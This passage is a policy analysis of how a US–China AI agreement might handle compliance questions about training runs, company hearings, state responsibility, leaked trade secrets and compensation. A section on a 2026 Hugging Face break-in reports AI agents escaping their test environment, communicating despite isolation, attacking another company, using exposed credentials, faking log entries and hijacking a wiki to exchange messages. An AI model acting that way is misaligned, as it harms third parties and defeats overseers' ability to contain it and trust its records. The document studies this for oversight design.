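To keep customer data out of the inspection, the cloud company's staff should operate the computers instead of the inspectors. If the inspectors need to see how Hall B divided its chips among customers, the staff can show them chip-hours under random customer codes, a list they can produce without opening any customer's files. The company often could not lawfully open those files for inspectors, because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that store the public's messages and files from giving the contents to the government without a warrant or the customer's consent.

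If one code accounted for a suspiciously large share of the chips, the inspectors would give that code to the national authority, which could look up the customer and decide whether it needed a separate warrant. The inspectors should never contact small customers such as a hospital that rents 50 chips to read scans.

The companies should rehearse all of this before a foreign team arrives. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended mock inspections for chemical plants, and a data centre has more people to coordinate than a chemical plant does. A rehearsal would show, for example, whether the landlord's night guard knows which tenant to call, and whether a technician can produce the Hall A log without displaying the name of an unreleased model.

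## Answering a compliance question that names a company

Most doubts about a data centre will reach its owner as a written question long before anyone proposes a visit. The following case and its figures are invented. The United States and China have limited each training run to 10²⁷ operations. The American declaration lists one run of 0.9 × 10²⁷ operations at a cluster of 500,000 chips. The Chinese delegation estimates that the cluster performed more than three times as many operations during the run, and asks for an explanation. It names the developer, because the whole industry knows who owns the building. The developer says about 71 per cent of the cluster's work during that time served customers.

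### The arithmetic behind the question

The Chinese analysts assumed that each chip could do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

500,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations

This figure covers everything the cluster did, but the limit applies to one run. A run would have broken the limit only if it took more than about 32 per cent of the cluster's work. The developer says this run took 29 per cent. If customers had accounted for 67 per cent instead of 71, and the run for all the rest, the run would have been unlawful.

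The question could still be a *fishing expedition*, a request that uses vague suspicion as an excuse to collect information. The Chinese side might believe the run was lawful but ask about it to learn how the developer divides its chips between training and customers. To prevent this, the agreement could require the asking side to identify the rule, the site, the dates and the reason for doubt, and to show that a violation was physically possible. The question about 500,000 chips meets these requirements, but a question about 50,000 of the same chips would not, because even at full speed they could do only 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A demand for a list of every job on the cluster would also fail.

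The Chemical Weapons Convention's executive council, made up of member governments, can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. A two-member commission has no neutral majority, so it has to rely on a written test. If the United States rejects a question under that test, it should say which part the question failed, so that the Chinese delegation can tell a proper refusal from a cover-up.

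### Hearing the company

The Convention gives a government 10 days to answer another government's doubts about its compliance. An AI commission could set the same deadline for a first answer and allow more time for the checks.

| Day | Step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Chinese delegation submits its question | It is fishing for commercial information |
| 1 | The national authority sends the question to the developer and orders it to keep all relevant records | Officials decide what happened without asking the developer |
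| 5 | The developer answers in writing and supplies records | The developer misleads its government |
| 10 | The American delegation gives a first answer | The government shields the developer |
| 30 | An agreed checker reports on a sample of the records | The sample misses the false entries |
| 60 | The commissioners close the matter or escalate it | Nobody closes it, and the suspicion lingers |

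Only governments belong to the commission, so a developer has no right to defend itself there, and its own government may not defend it very hard. If a summit were a week away, for example, the US government might find it convenient to concede a violation and blame the company.

Something similar happened to Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed him as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. The European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him in 2008, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list.

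American courts have also protected companies in security cases. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the company should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

An AI developer needs at least the same protection before its government concedes a violation or punishes it. It should receive the question, the unclassified reasons for it and enough time to reply with a lawyer's help. It should also see the parts of the draft American answer that describe its conduct, so it can correct mistakes. This would also help the government. If the Chinese companies named in the September advisory on distillation had seen a draft, they could have pointed out the odd dates.

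A developer's right to be heard does not let it block the answer. If it stays silent, officials can decide on the evidence they have. Under American law, a company cannot claim the right against self-incrimination to withhold its records, but individual employees can claim it for themselves, so an engineer who fears prosecution may refuse an interview.

### Testing the developer's 71 per cent

The developer's answer needs a unit, because "71 per cent of the work" could refer to operations or to chip-hours. The cluster provided 1.08 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and the remaining 29 per cent is about 313 million. Those hours would produce 0.9 × 10²⁷ operations at 40 per cent of full speed, and slightly more than 10²⁷ at 45 per cent. The national authority has to measure the speed of the run itself, because training often uses chips more fully than answering customers does, and an average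 of 40 per cent across the cluster could conceal an unlawful run.

It also has to decide what counts as serving customers. In *reinforcement learning*, a common stage of training, a model produces many answers, a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing those answers uses the chips in much the same way as serving customers. If 5 per cent of the work reported as serving customers had been for reinforcement learning, and the agreement counted it as training, the run would total about 1.01 × 10²⁷ operations. A developer could misclassify this work in good faith if the agreement was unclear.

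| Record | Who holds it | What it helps to show | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job log | Developer | Which chips did the declared run, and when | National authority; the checker sees sampled days |
| Training log, with its original hash | Developer | The size of the run | The checker, inside a secure enclave |
| Usage counts and bills | Developer; large customers have their own invoices | How much work served customers | National authority, without customers' messages |
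| Power readings | Site operator and electricity supplier | How busy the cluster was | National authority |
| Interview notes | National authority | Whether staff know of another run | National authority |

The Chinese delegation would receive the results of these checks but none of the underlying records.

Officials can test the developer's explanation fairly well against usage counts. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If the customers' model used 200 billion parameters per token, 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations would correspond to about 5.5 quadrillion tokens. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, sales would be $5.5 billion. If the developer's accounts showed sales of only $1 billion, officials would need evidence that free users or lower prices explained the difference.

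Power readings are weaker evidence. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell what a cluster is running from measures such as power use if a government were trying to deceive the checker, although temporary access to the code could help. They are more optimistic about interviews. They also describe a tamper-resistant processor that could sit beside each AI chip and save snapshots of its memory. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

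A developer could mislead its government by labeling some training as customer work. To discourage this, the national authority should compare the job log with usage counts for all 90 days. It should also offer leniency to a developer that corrects its own figures before anyone else finds the error, since the government needs the truth quickly.

### What the delegation may say

The American delegation should disclose only what is needed to resolve the doubt. The figure of 71 per cent seems harmless, but it would give away the size of the cluster's total workload. China already knows the declared run, 0.9 × 10²⁷. If it learns that this was 29 per cent of the total, it can divide one figure by the other and confirm its estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁷. The delegation could instead say:

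> The declared run used less than 10²⁷ operations. No other run at this site reached the limit during those dates. Our national authority compared the job log with usage records for all 90 days. The agreed checker has confirmed the results for five days that your delegation chose.

This answer omits the customers' names, the developer's sales and the efficiency of its training. The Chinese delegation does learn who checked what. If the answering delegation replied on day 10, before the checker had finished, it would have to leave out the answer's last sentence and label the rest provisional.

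Letting the Chinese delegation choose the days makes it harder for Washington to shield the developer, but five days is a small sample. The cluster does about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations a day, so the developer could hide a run just above the limit by relabelling three days of training as customer work. Five random days would have a 16 per cent chance of including at least one of those three. If the true run were twice the limit, the developer would have to relabel about 32 days, and the chance would rise to about 90 per cent. The sample would therefore probably miss a small violation, and repeating segments of the declared run would not reveal it, because the false entries would be in the customer records.

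Governments often defend their companies before examining the evidence, as China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, did over distillation. Stan observed that neither government stood to gain from a detailed argument about distillation just before the September summit. A commission needs deadlines partly because there will usually be another upcoming summit that gives governments a reason to delay.

### When a state answers for a private company

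If the checks showed that the developer had hidden an unlawful run, China would want to know whether the United States had broken the agreement or only the company had broken American law.

The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under them, a state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its international obligations and counts as the state's own. The second condition is called *attribution*.

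The conduct of officials counts as the state's own, as does the conduct of a company that exercises governmental powers, follows a government's instructions, or acts under its direction or control. A government can also take responsibility for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. Funding alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels. It did not attribute their abuses to the United States, because there was no proof that the US government had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

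By this standard, an unlawful training run would be an act of the United States if the Pentagon ordered it, but not if a developer carried it out for profit and hid it from officials.

A state can still be responsible for failing to prevent or stop what a company does. Its duty of *due diligence* is to make reasonable efforts, judged by what the government knew and could have done. After Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but held that Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders approved the occupation, the militants' continued conduct became an act of the state.

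The wording of an AI agreement would determine which of these duties applied. The table assumes that the developer acted for itself.

| The government's promise | Officials checked carefully but the developer fooled them | Officials ignored a clear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Not to carry out unlawful runs itself | No breach | No breach of this promise |
| To take reasonable steps to prevent them | No breach | Breach |
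| To guarantee that none takes place on its territory | Breach | Breach |

The two stronger promises have precedents. Under the law of the sea, a government that sponsors a deep-sea mining company must make and enforce suitable rules. An international tribunal advised in 2011 that the government is not automatically liable if the company breaks them. The stricter Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments internationally responsible for private activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities.

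For AI training runs, a duty to take reasonable steps is probably better than a guarantee of compliance, which would punish a government even if a developer had deceived it. But that duty would reward governments for staying ignorant unless the agreement also listed the checks that officials had to make. Declarations need a separate, stricter rule. A government makes its own declarations, so they are clearly attributable to it, and it should have to correct a false one whatever caused the error.

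It would be difficult to prove from abroad what officials knew. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain sued Albania after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But since Albania controlled the area and Britain could not investigate there, the court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, and concluded that Albania must have known. China could make a similar argument about a data centre it could not enter, citing its chip purchases and power use as evidence.

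None of this limits computing today. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two sides announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but these do not clearly oblige either government to answer for a company's training run.

### Closing the question or escalating it

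If the checks support the developer, the commissioners should sign a short note stating that the matter is closed and listing the facts they relied on. The note can use the code for the run instead of the developer's name. The developer should receive written confirmation that its government considers it cleared. The matter should reopen only if new evidence appears.

An honest mistake could end with a corrected declaration. If the developer had left out 0.15 × 10²⁷ operations of reinforcement learning, the true figure would be 1.05 × 10²⁷, 5 per cent over the limit. The government would have to report the violation, but it could reasonably treat the developer differently from one that had falsified its logs. It might lock away the model while the commission decided what to do with it. A developer accused of fraud should get a full hearing in an American court, with the commission's papers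 under seal.

The question about Soviet missile silos stayed open for more than three years, which would be far too slow for AI. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can request a special session of all members if its doubts remain 60 days after it takes them to the executive council. In a two-country commission, unresolved doubts would go next to a meeting of ministers, perhaps with a proposal for a site visit.

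If the United States still refused to provide evidence, China could suspend some of its own declarations. The 2001 articles allow an injured state to respond to a breach in ways that would normally be unlawful, but the response must be proportionate and aim to restore compliance. The injured state must first ask the other state to comply, and must normally give notice and offer to negotiate. An unanswered question does not by itself prove a breach, so the agreement should specify when silence justifies a suspension. The developer should have a chance to reply before either government publicly accuses it.

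### The Hugging Face break-in

A single company can hold much of the evidence about an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Any foreign government that wanted to know what happened depended heavily on OpenAI, although no government had a treaty right to ask about the incident and it did not concern a compute limit.

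On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI says it detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July. It informed Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI did not know for a week what its agents had done.

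If China had asked on 17 July whether an American developer was responsible, OpenAI could have issued a false denial in good faith, and Washington could have unknowingly passed it on. A first answer to a compliance question should therefore state what the company has checked as well as what it believes.

OpenAI's account also changed as it learned more. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been trying to obtain solutions to the test. A week later, it added that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services during the incident. It also disclosed that the more capable of the two models involved was an internal research prototype, which it had since deactivated and encrypted.

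OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

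METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This differs from OpenAI's first explanation and suggests that outside investigators can improve on a company's good-faith account.

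For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators then chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An AI commission could use the same technique by choosing entries from a developer's bills and looking for the matching jobs in its log.

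AI agents had deliberately faked entries in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The examples METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler changes. A developer could therefore submit a log in good faith that its own AI agents had altered, and the rules for companies and governments do not cover this danger. Developers should store logs meant for a compliance commission on systems that their agents cannot edit.

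The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. A Chinese delegation would be very unlikely to accept an American model as the main tool for analyzing evidence about an American developer.

OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. It defined the dates, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of its own investigation. METR could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR said that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed except where the report noted it. METR acknowledged that, when editing the report, it had considered the risk of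 discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. This candour makes the findings more credible, but an investigator for a compliance commission should not have to worry about being invited back.

A foreign government could have checked some facts through the victim, Hugging Face, which reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But it could not have tested the prototype, or confirmed OpenAI's assurances that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical was missing from the days before OpenAI wiped an earlier set of messages on 6 July. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes how a newspaper run by China's science ministry relied heavily on the two published investigations and Western media. Chinese intelligence may have known more, but it would have had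 trouble using secret information in an open dispute.

An unlawful training run would be harder to investigate than the break-in, because no victim would have a separate set of logs. The best substitutes would be records from cloud companies, customers and electricity suppliers.

Nothing published suggests that the American government directed OpenAI's agents, so the break-in would not be attributable to the United States. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital, China might argue that the United States had failed to exercise due diligence, but it would have to show that American officials knew of the danger or should have known. Governments also disagree about whether international law imposes such a general duty in cyberspace. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish one. An AI agreement could settle the matter between its members by requiring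 each government to investigate credible warnings and stop attacks under way.

The American position before the September talks was less demanding. Officials had floated asking laboratories to "police themselves", according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Self-policing may produce useful warnings, but a government that relied on it entirely would struggle to prove its diligence after an attack. METR has urged developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A government could make that compulsory and set the terms of access before an incident occurred.

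The European Union already has some legal power over foreign developers. Its AI Office can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models and fine them for incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. OpenAI has filed a report with the European Commission about a separate incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. The Commission would not say when it received the report, though the law requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

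The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that this reporting duty begins only when a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack, so even a regulator with power over the company might have had no right to a report about it. An agreement on training runs would have to cover unreleased models explicitly.

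## Responding to a leak and compensating the company

Every check on a developer shows its records to more people, and one of them may eventually leak something. In a hypothetical case, Chinese officials question an American developer's training run and read an extract from its log at the American embassy in Beijing. The extract reveals a training method that cuts the compute a run needs by a fifth. Four months later, a photograph of one page of the extract appears on a Chinese engineers' forum.

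### The first month

The national authority should first stop the page from spreading. It can close the reading room, collect any printed pages and ask the forum to delete the photograph, without confirming that it is genuine. Acting quickly also protects the developer's legal rights. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about a pesticide maker's test data, that information an industry generally knows cannot be a trade secret. A method that one rival has seen may still be secret from the others.

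Officials should tell the developer about the leak within hours, because its engineers can judge what the leaked page reveals. They should tell the other government the same day, but identify the page only by its document number. If they described it as the developer's best method for saving compute, the Chinese side would know which page to study.

The next step is to find out who had access. Under the illustrative grades suggested earlier, five officials and two advisers on each side could read a log extract, so there are at most 14 authorised readers. The developer may have 200 engineers who know the method, and some may have left for other companies. Each government should question its own readers and give the other a list of their names and the dates of their visits. If the leak followed a site inspection, the FBI agent who accompanied the inspectors would be a useful witness.

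After a leak, the United States could stop showing log extracts but keep sending coded run records and incident alerts. The pause needs a time limit, perhaps 30 days with one extension, because a government hiding an unlawful run could use a leak as a reason to withhold the extracts. Checks inside a secure enclave could continue during the pause.

The developer should also write down who knew the method, what it cost to develop and how long the company expected to stay ahead. An estimate made in the first week after the leak will be more credible than one that lawyers prepare a year later. The developer can then seek money from its own government or from a company that used the method, while the United States asks China to punish the leaker and pay for the damage.

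### When disclosure becomes a taking

Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets if state law treats them as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data on its pesticides and objected when Congress let the agency disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The result depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

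| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency would not disclose trade secrets that the company had marked | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | The agency could disclose most safety data | No |

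The Trade Secrets Act did not count as a promise of confidentiality to Monsanto, so a developer that relied only on that Act would have a weak claim for compensation. A specific promise in an AI reporting statute would make the claim much stronger.

This gives Congress a financial reason to promise very little, but developers would then have less reason to trust the system. A better approach is to tell developers exactly which facts officials will share and promise to protect everything else. The developer in the example could not easily complain that China learned the size of its run, but it could complain if China learned its method. The pesticide law also had a restriction that would suit AI. The EPA could release safety data to the American public but could not give it to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original company's consent.

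The *Monsanto* ruling also held that the lower court should not have blocked the disclosures in advance, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards. A developer would likewise struggle to stop a declaration with a takings claim, though it might have other grounds, such as a missing export licence.

### Later cases and what they mean for AI

Courts have rarely applied these rules to trade secrets since 1984. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, identifies only one case in which a court struck down an entire law for taking trade secrets without compensation. In that case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, the law was a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was unconstitutional. One thought that publishing a secret destroys the whole property right, while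 the other weighed several factors.

The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) took the second approach. Oregon required drug companies to report prices and costs, and could publish their trade secrets if the public interest required it. The court said judges must consider the company's reasonable expectations, the economic harm and the character of the government's action. It rejected the claim that every disclosure would be a taking, partly because drug companies have long faced heavy regulation and should expect more. Oregon had not yet published any of the thousands of trade secrets companies had claimed.

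The case may not be over. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, the companies have petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their secrets. Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* that the Court asked for the federal government's views in June. For now, AI developers can argue that they have faced much less regulation than drug companies, but each new reporting law weakens that argument.

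Developers can also point to *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which read *Monsanto* narrowly. The government had argued that raisin growers gave up part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. The Supreme Court replied that selling raisins was not a special government benefit and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A developer would say that training a model is more like selling raisins than selling pesticides, and the government would say the opposite.

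In December 2025, xAI made a takings claim in a suit to block a California law that makes AI developers publish general information about their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but thought xAI had described its own too abstractly. LawAI notes that other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already published their summaries. xAI appealed and filed its opening brief in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

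The xAI ruling shows why a leak claim needs a closed hearing. To prove that it lost a secret, a developer has to describe the secret precisely, and doing so in open court would make it public. Musser recommends a way to claim compensation outside the courts, pointing out that the pesticide law sent disputes to arbitration first. He also notes that the government sometimes owes nothing when it takes property in an emergency. That could matter if officials had to reveal a model's weakness to stop an attack already under way.

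### Claims under section 103

Ordinary takings law fits a deliberate government disclosure better than an unauthorised leak. In 1997, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro warned chemical companies that suing over a leaked secret would be costly and unlikely to recover the full loss. Section 103 of the 1998 Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act made such claims easier. It lets a company claim compensation from the US government for a taking by an American official or by an employee of the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body. The United States does not employ the OPCW's inspectors, but the section treats their actions under the treaty as US government actions for a public purpose.

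A claim proceeds as follows:

1. The company gives the national authority at least a year's notice before filing in the Court of Federal Claims. This year does not count towards the legal deadline for suing.
2. During the year, the national authority pursues whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate.
3. In court, the company has to establish a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if nobody rebuts it, that an OPCW official or inspector revealed or took its information without authorisation.
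4. If it does so, the government has to disprove the claim.

In deciding whether the company has met its initial burden, the court considers the information's value, availability and significance; how far it rests on patents or trade secrets; and whether similar technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. The Act does not use these factors to set the payment, and it contains no formula for calculating it.

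The United States also cannot use sovereign immunity, a government's usual protection from lawsuits, to defeat a takings claim or a claim for a *tort* (a civil wrong such as negligence). If a tort by an American official or an inspector leads to foreign people or businesses unlawfully acquiring or using an American company's property, the company can sue those people or businesses. If a foreign national causes damage while inspecting on their country's behalf, and that country refuses to repay the United States for it, the Attorney General can sue the country.

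An AI statute should cover members of both delegations and their advisers, which would take more than replacing "OPCW" with the name of the commission. With that change alone, section 103 would not cover a Chinese diplomat who photographed the page, because the diplomat would be neither an American official nor an international inspector. The burden-of-proof clause needs the same correction. It mentions only OPCW officials and inspectors, so it is unclear what a company must show when an American official leaks its secret.

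A year's notice is also too long, because the developer's method might be common knowledge by the time it could file. Ninety days of diplomacy followed by arbitration would be more sensible, with an arbitrator who has a security clearance and no ties to a rival developer.

### The missing record of claims

The Act should have produced a public record of how well this system works. Under 22 U.S.C. § 6728, the President must report to Congress every year on inspections, in classified and unclassified form. Each report must identify anyone who claims to have lost trade secrets, explain what happened and describe the government's efforts to obtain redress. It must also cover possible industrial espionage and misconduct by inspectors.

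Even so, it is unclear whether any company has ever claimed such a loss, and no well-known court ruling applies section 103. A lack of claims could mean that the inspectors are careful, that chemical companies show them little of value, or that companies do not notice leaks. An AI statute should require officials to publish the number of claims and the amounts paid each year. Officials could keep the developers' names in the classified version, since rivals might learn from them which model to study.

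### Proving where a method came from

The invented case is fairly easy because of the photograph on the forum. It would be harder if no page ever appeared but a Chinese developer started using the same method four months after the embassy visit. The developer may have done nothing wrong, since trade secret law does not protect against independent discovery or reverse engineering, as LearnChemE explains.

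Suppose investigators initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the method leaked through the commission. If it did leak, they would expect a 90 per cent chance that the Chinese developer would be using it by now. If it did not, they think there was a 30 per cent chance that the developer would have found it some other way. Once they learn that it is using the method, the chance of a leak becomes:

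(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43 per cent

That is more than double the original estimate but still below 50%, so the American developer would probably lose an ordinary civil case on this evidence.

A copied detail would be much better evidence. Suppose the Chinese version also contains a setting that the American engineers chose arbitrarily. If someone copying the method would have a 50 per cent chance of keeping this setting, and someone working independently would have a 1 per cent chance of choosing it, the probability of a leak rises to about 97 per cent. A developer could make harmless changes to each copy it supplies, such as to the spacing, to identify the source of a leaked page. These changes must not alter any fact that the other government relies on to check compliance.

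The American developer may never see the setting in the Chinese version, because China restricts what companies can send to foreign courts. A rule that shifts the burden of proof could therefore decide the case. Under such a rule, if the developer made a prima facie case, the US government would have to show that the method had not leaked through the commission, and it would not have access to the Chinese records either.

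It might also have to contradict itself. To avoid paying, it would argue that the Chinese developer probably found the method independently. If it lost, it would have to ask China to reimburse it for the leak it had just denied.

### Putting a price on the method

The developer could measure its loss by what a rival would have paid for a licence, by the profit it lost when its lead ended early, or by what the research cost. In the invented example below, being ahead earns the developer an extra $30 million a month, and one Chinese rival spends $125 million a month on training and could save a fifth of that. The licence price assumes the two companies would split the saving equally.

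| Measure | Rival would have found the method in eight months | Rival would have found it in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Licence value | $100 million | $37.5 million |
| Lost lead time | $240 million | $90 million |
| Research cost | $40 million | $40 million |

Research cost is the easiest measure to document but the least informative. It stays the same whether the rival was three months behind or eight, and it usually leaves out the failed projects that preceded a success. In *Monsanto*, the company had spent more than $23.6 million on the disputed data, but it also tested about 10,000 chemicals for every one it successfully sold.

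A licence price is more useful if similar deals exist. Under the pesticide law, a company had exclusive use of data on certain new ingredients for ten years, and for 15 years later applicants could use other data if they offered to pay. An AI developer would probably refuse to license its best method to a Chinese competitor at any price, and export controls might forbid the deal anyway. An arbitrator would therefore have to set the price by imagining a negotiation that neither company wanted.

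Lost lead time comes closest to the reasoning in *Monsanto*, where the U.S. Supreme Court located a secret's value in the competitive advantage of having it exclusively and treated the owner's continued ability to use the data as irrelevant. But this measure depends heavily on when rivals would have caught up, and the developer has a reason to overstate how long that would have taken. The arbitrator should examine the developer's earlier internal estimates and how quickly competitors matched its previous methods. A licence estimate can then help test whether the result is plausible.

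### Would automatic sanctions help?

Section 103 also uses sanctions to try to make foreigners pay for leaks they caused or encouraged. Once the United States has been held liable for a leak by a foreign OPCW employee, that employee and any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak face sanctions for at least ten years. These sanctions block assets in the United States, stop American bank loans and ban certain exports. A foreign government faces sanctions for at least five years if persuasive information shows that it encouraged the leak.

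A separate visa ban covers OPCW employees who wilfully leak secrets if the leak causes a loss for which the United States is held liable. It also covers people who trade in stolen business information, and senior officers and controlling shareholders of companies involved in a leak. The ban extends to their spouses and minor children.

The case for mandatory sanctions is that a President preparing for a summit might otherwise ignore a leak. The Act allows the President to waive sanctions on a country for national security reasons, but not sanctions on a company. This is sensible, since a company that profits from a stolen method should not escape punishment because its government has something to offer.

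The deterrent is weaker than the length of the sanctions suggests, because the government may suspend them once the offender has fully compensated the United States. In the example, a Chinese developer could save $200 million over eight months by using the method. If it had a 10 per cent chance of being caught and having to repay a $240 million loss, its expected payment would be only $24 million. Ten years of sanctions might still deter a company with large American investments, but they would be less likely to deter one that had few American customers and already could not buy the best American chips.

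If applied to China, the sanctions on countries would be either too weak or too disruptive. Ending arms sales and foreign aid would have little effect, because Washington has suspended arms sales to China since 1989 and China receives very little aid. But the sanctions would also bar state-owned airlines, including China's three largest, from landing in the United States. Beijing would almost certainly retaliate, and the two governments could lose the agreement over a leak worth a few hundred million dollars. Beijing would also want matching powers, so China could ban an American developer for ten years if a Chinese court decided that the developer had encouraged a leak.

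An AI agreement should therefore require sanctions on a company only after a panel with members from both countries, or a neutral arbitrator, finds that the company knowingly used the secret. The minimum payment should be more than the loss, perhaps three times as much, because many leaks will go unproved. Sanctions on a government should remain optional.

Governments could make payment more routine by each depositing, say, $500 million with a neutral bank and agreeing that the arbitrator may draw on a government's deposit when its officials leak a secret. An American developer, for example, would receive its money without waiting for the US government to collect from China, and neither government would have to ground the other's airlines to force payment.
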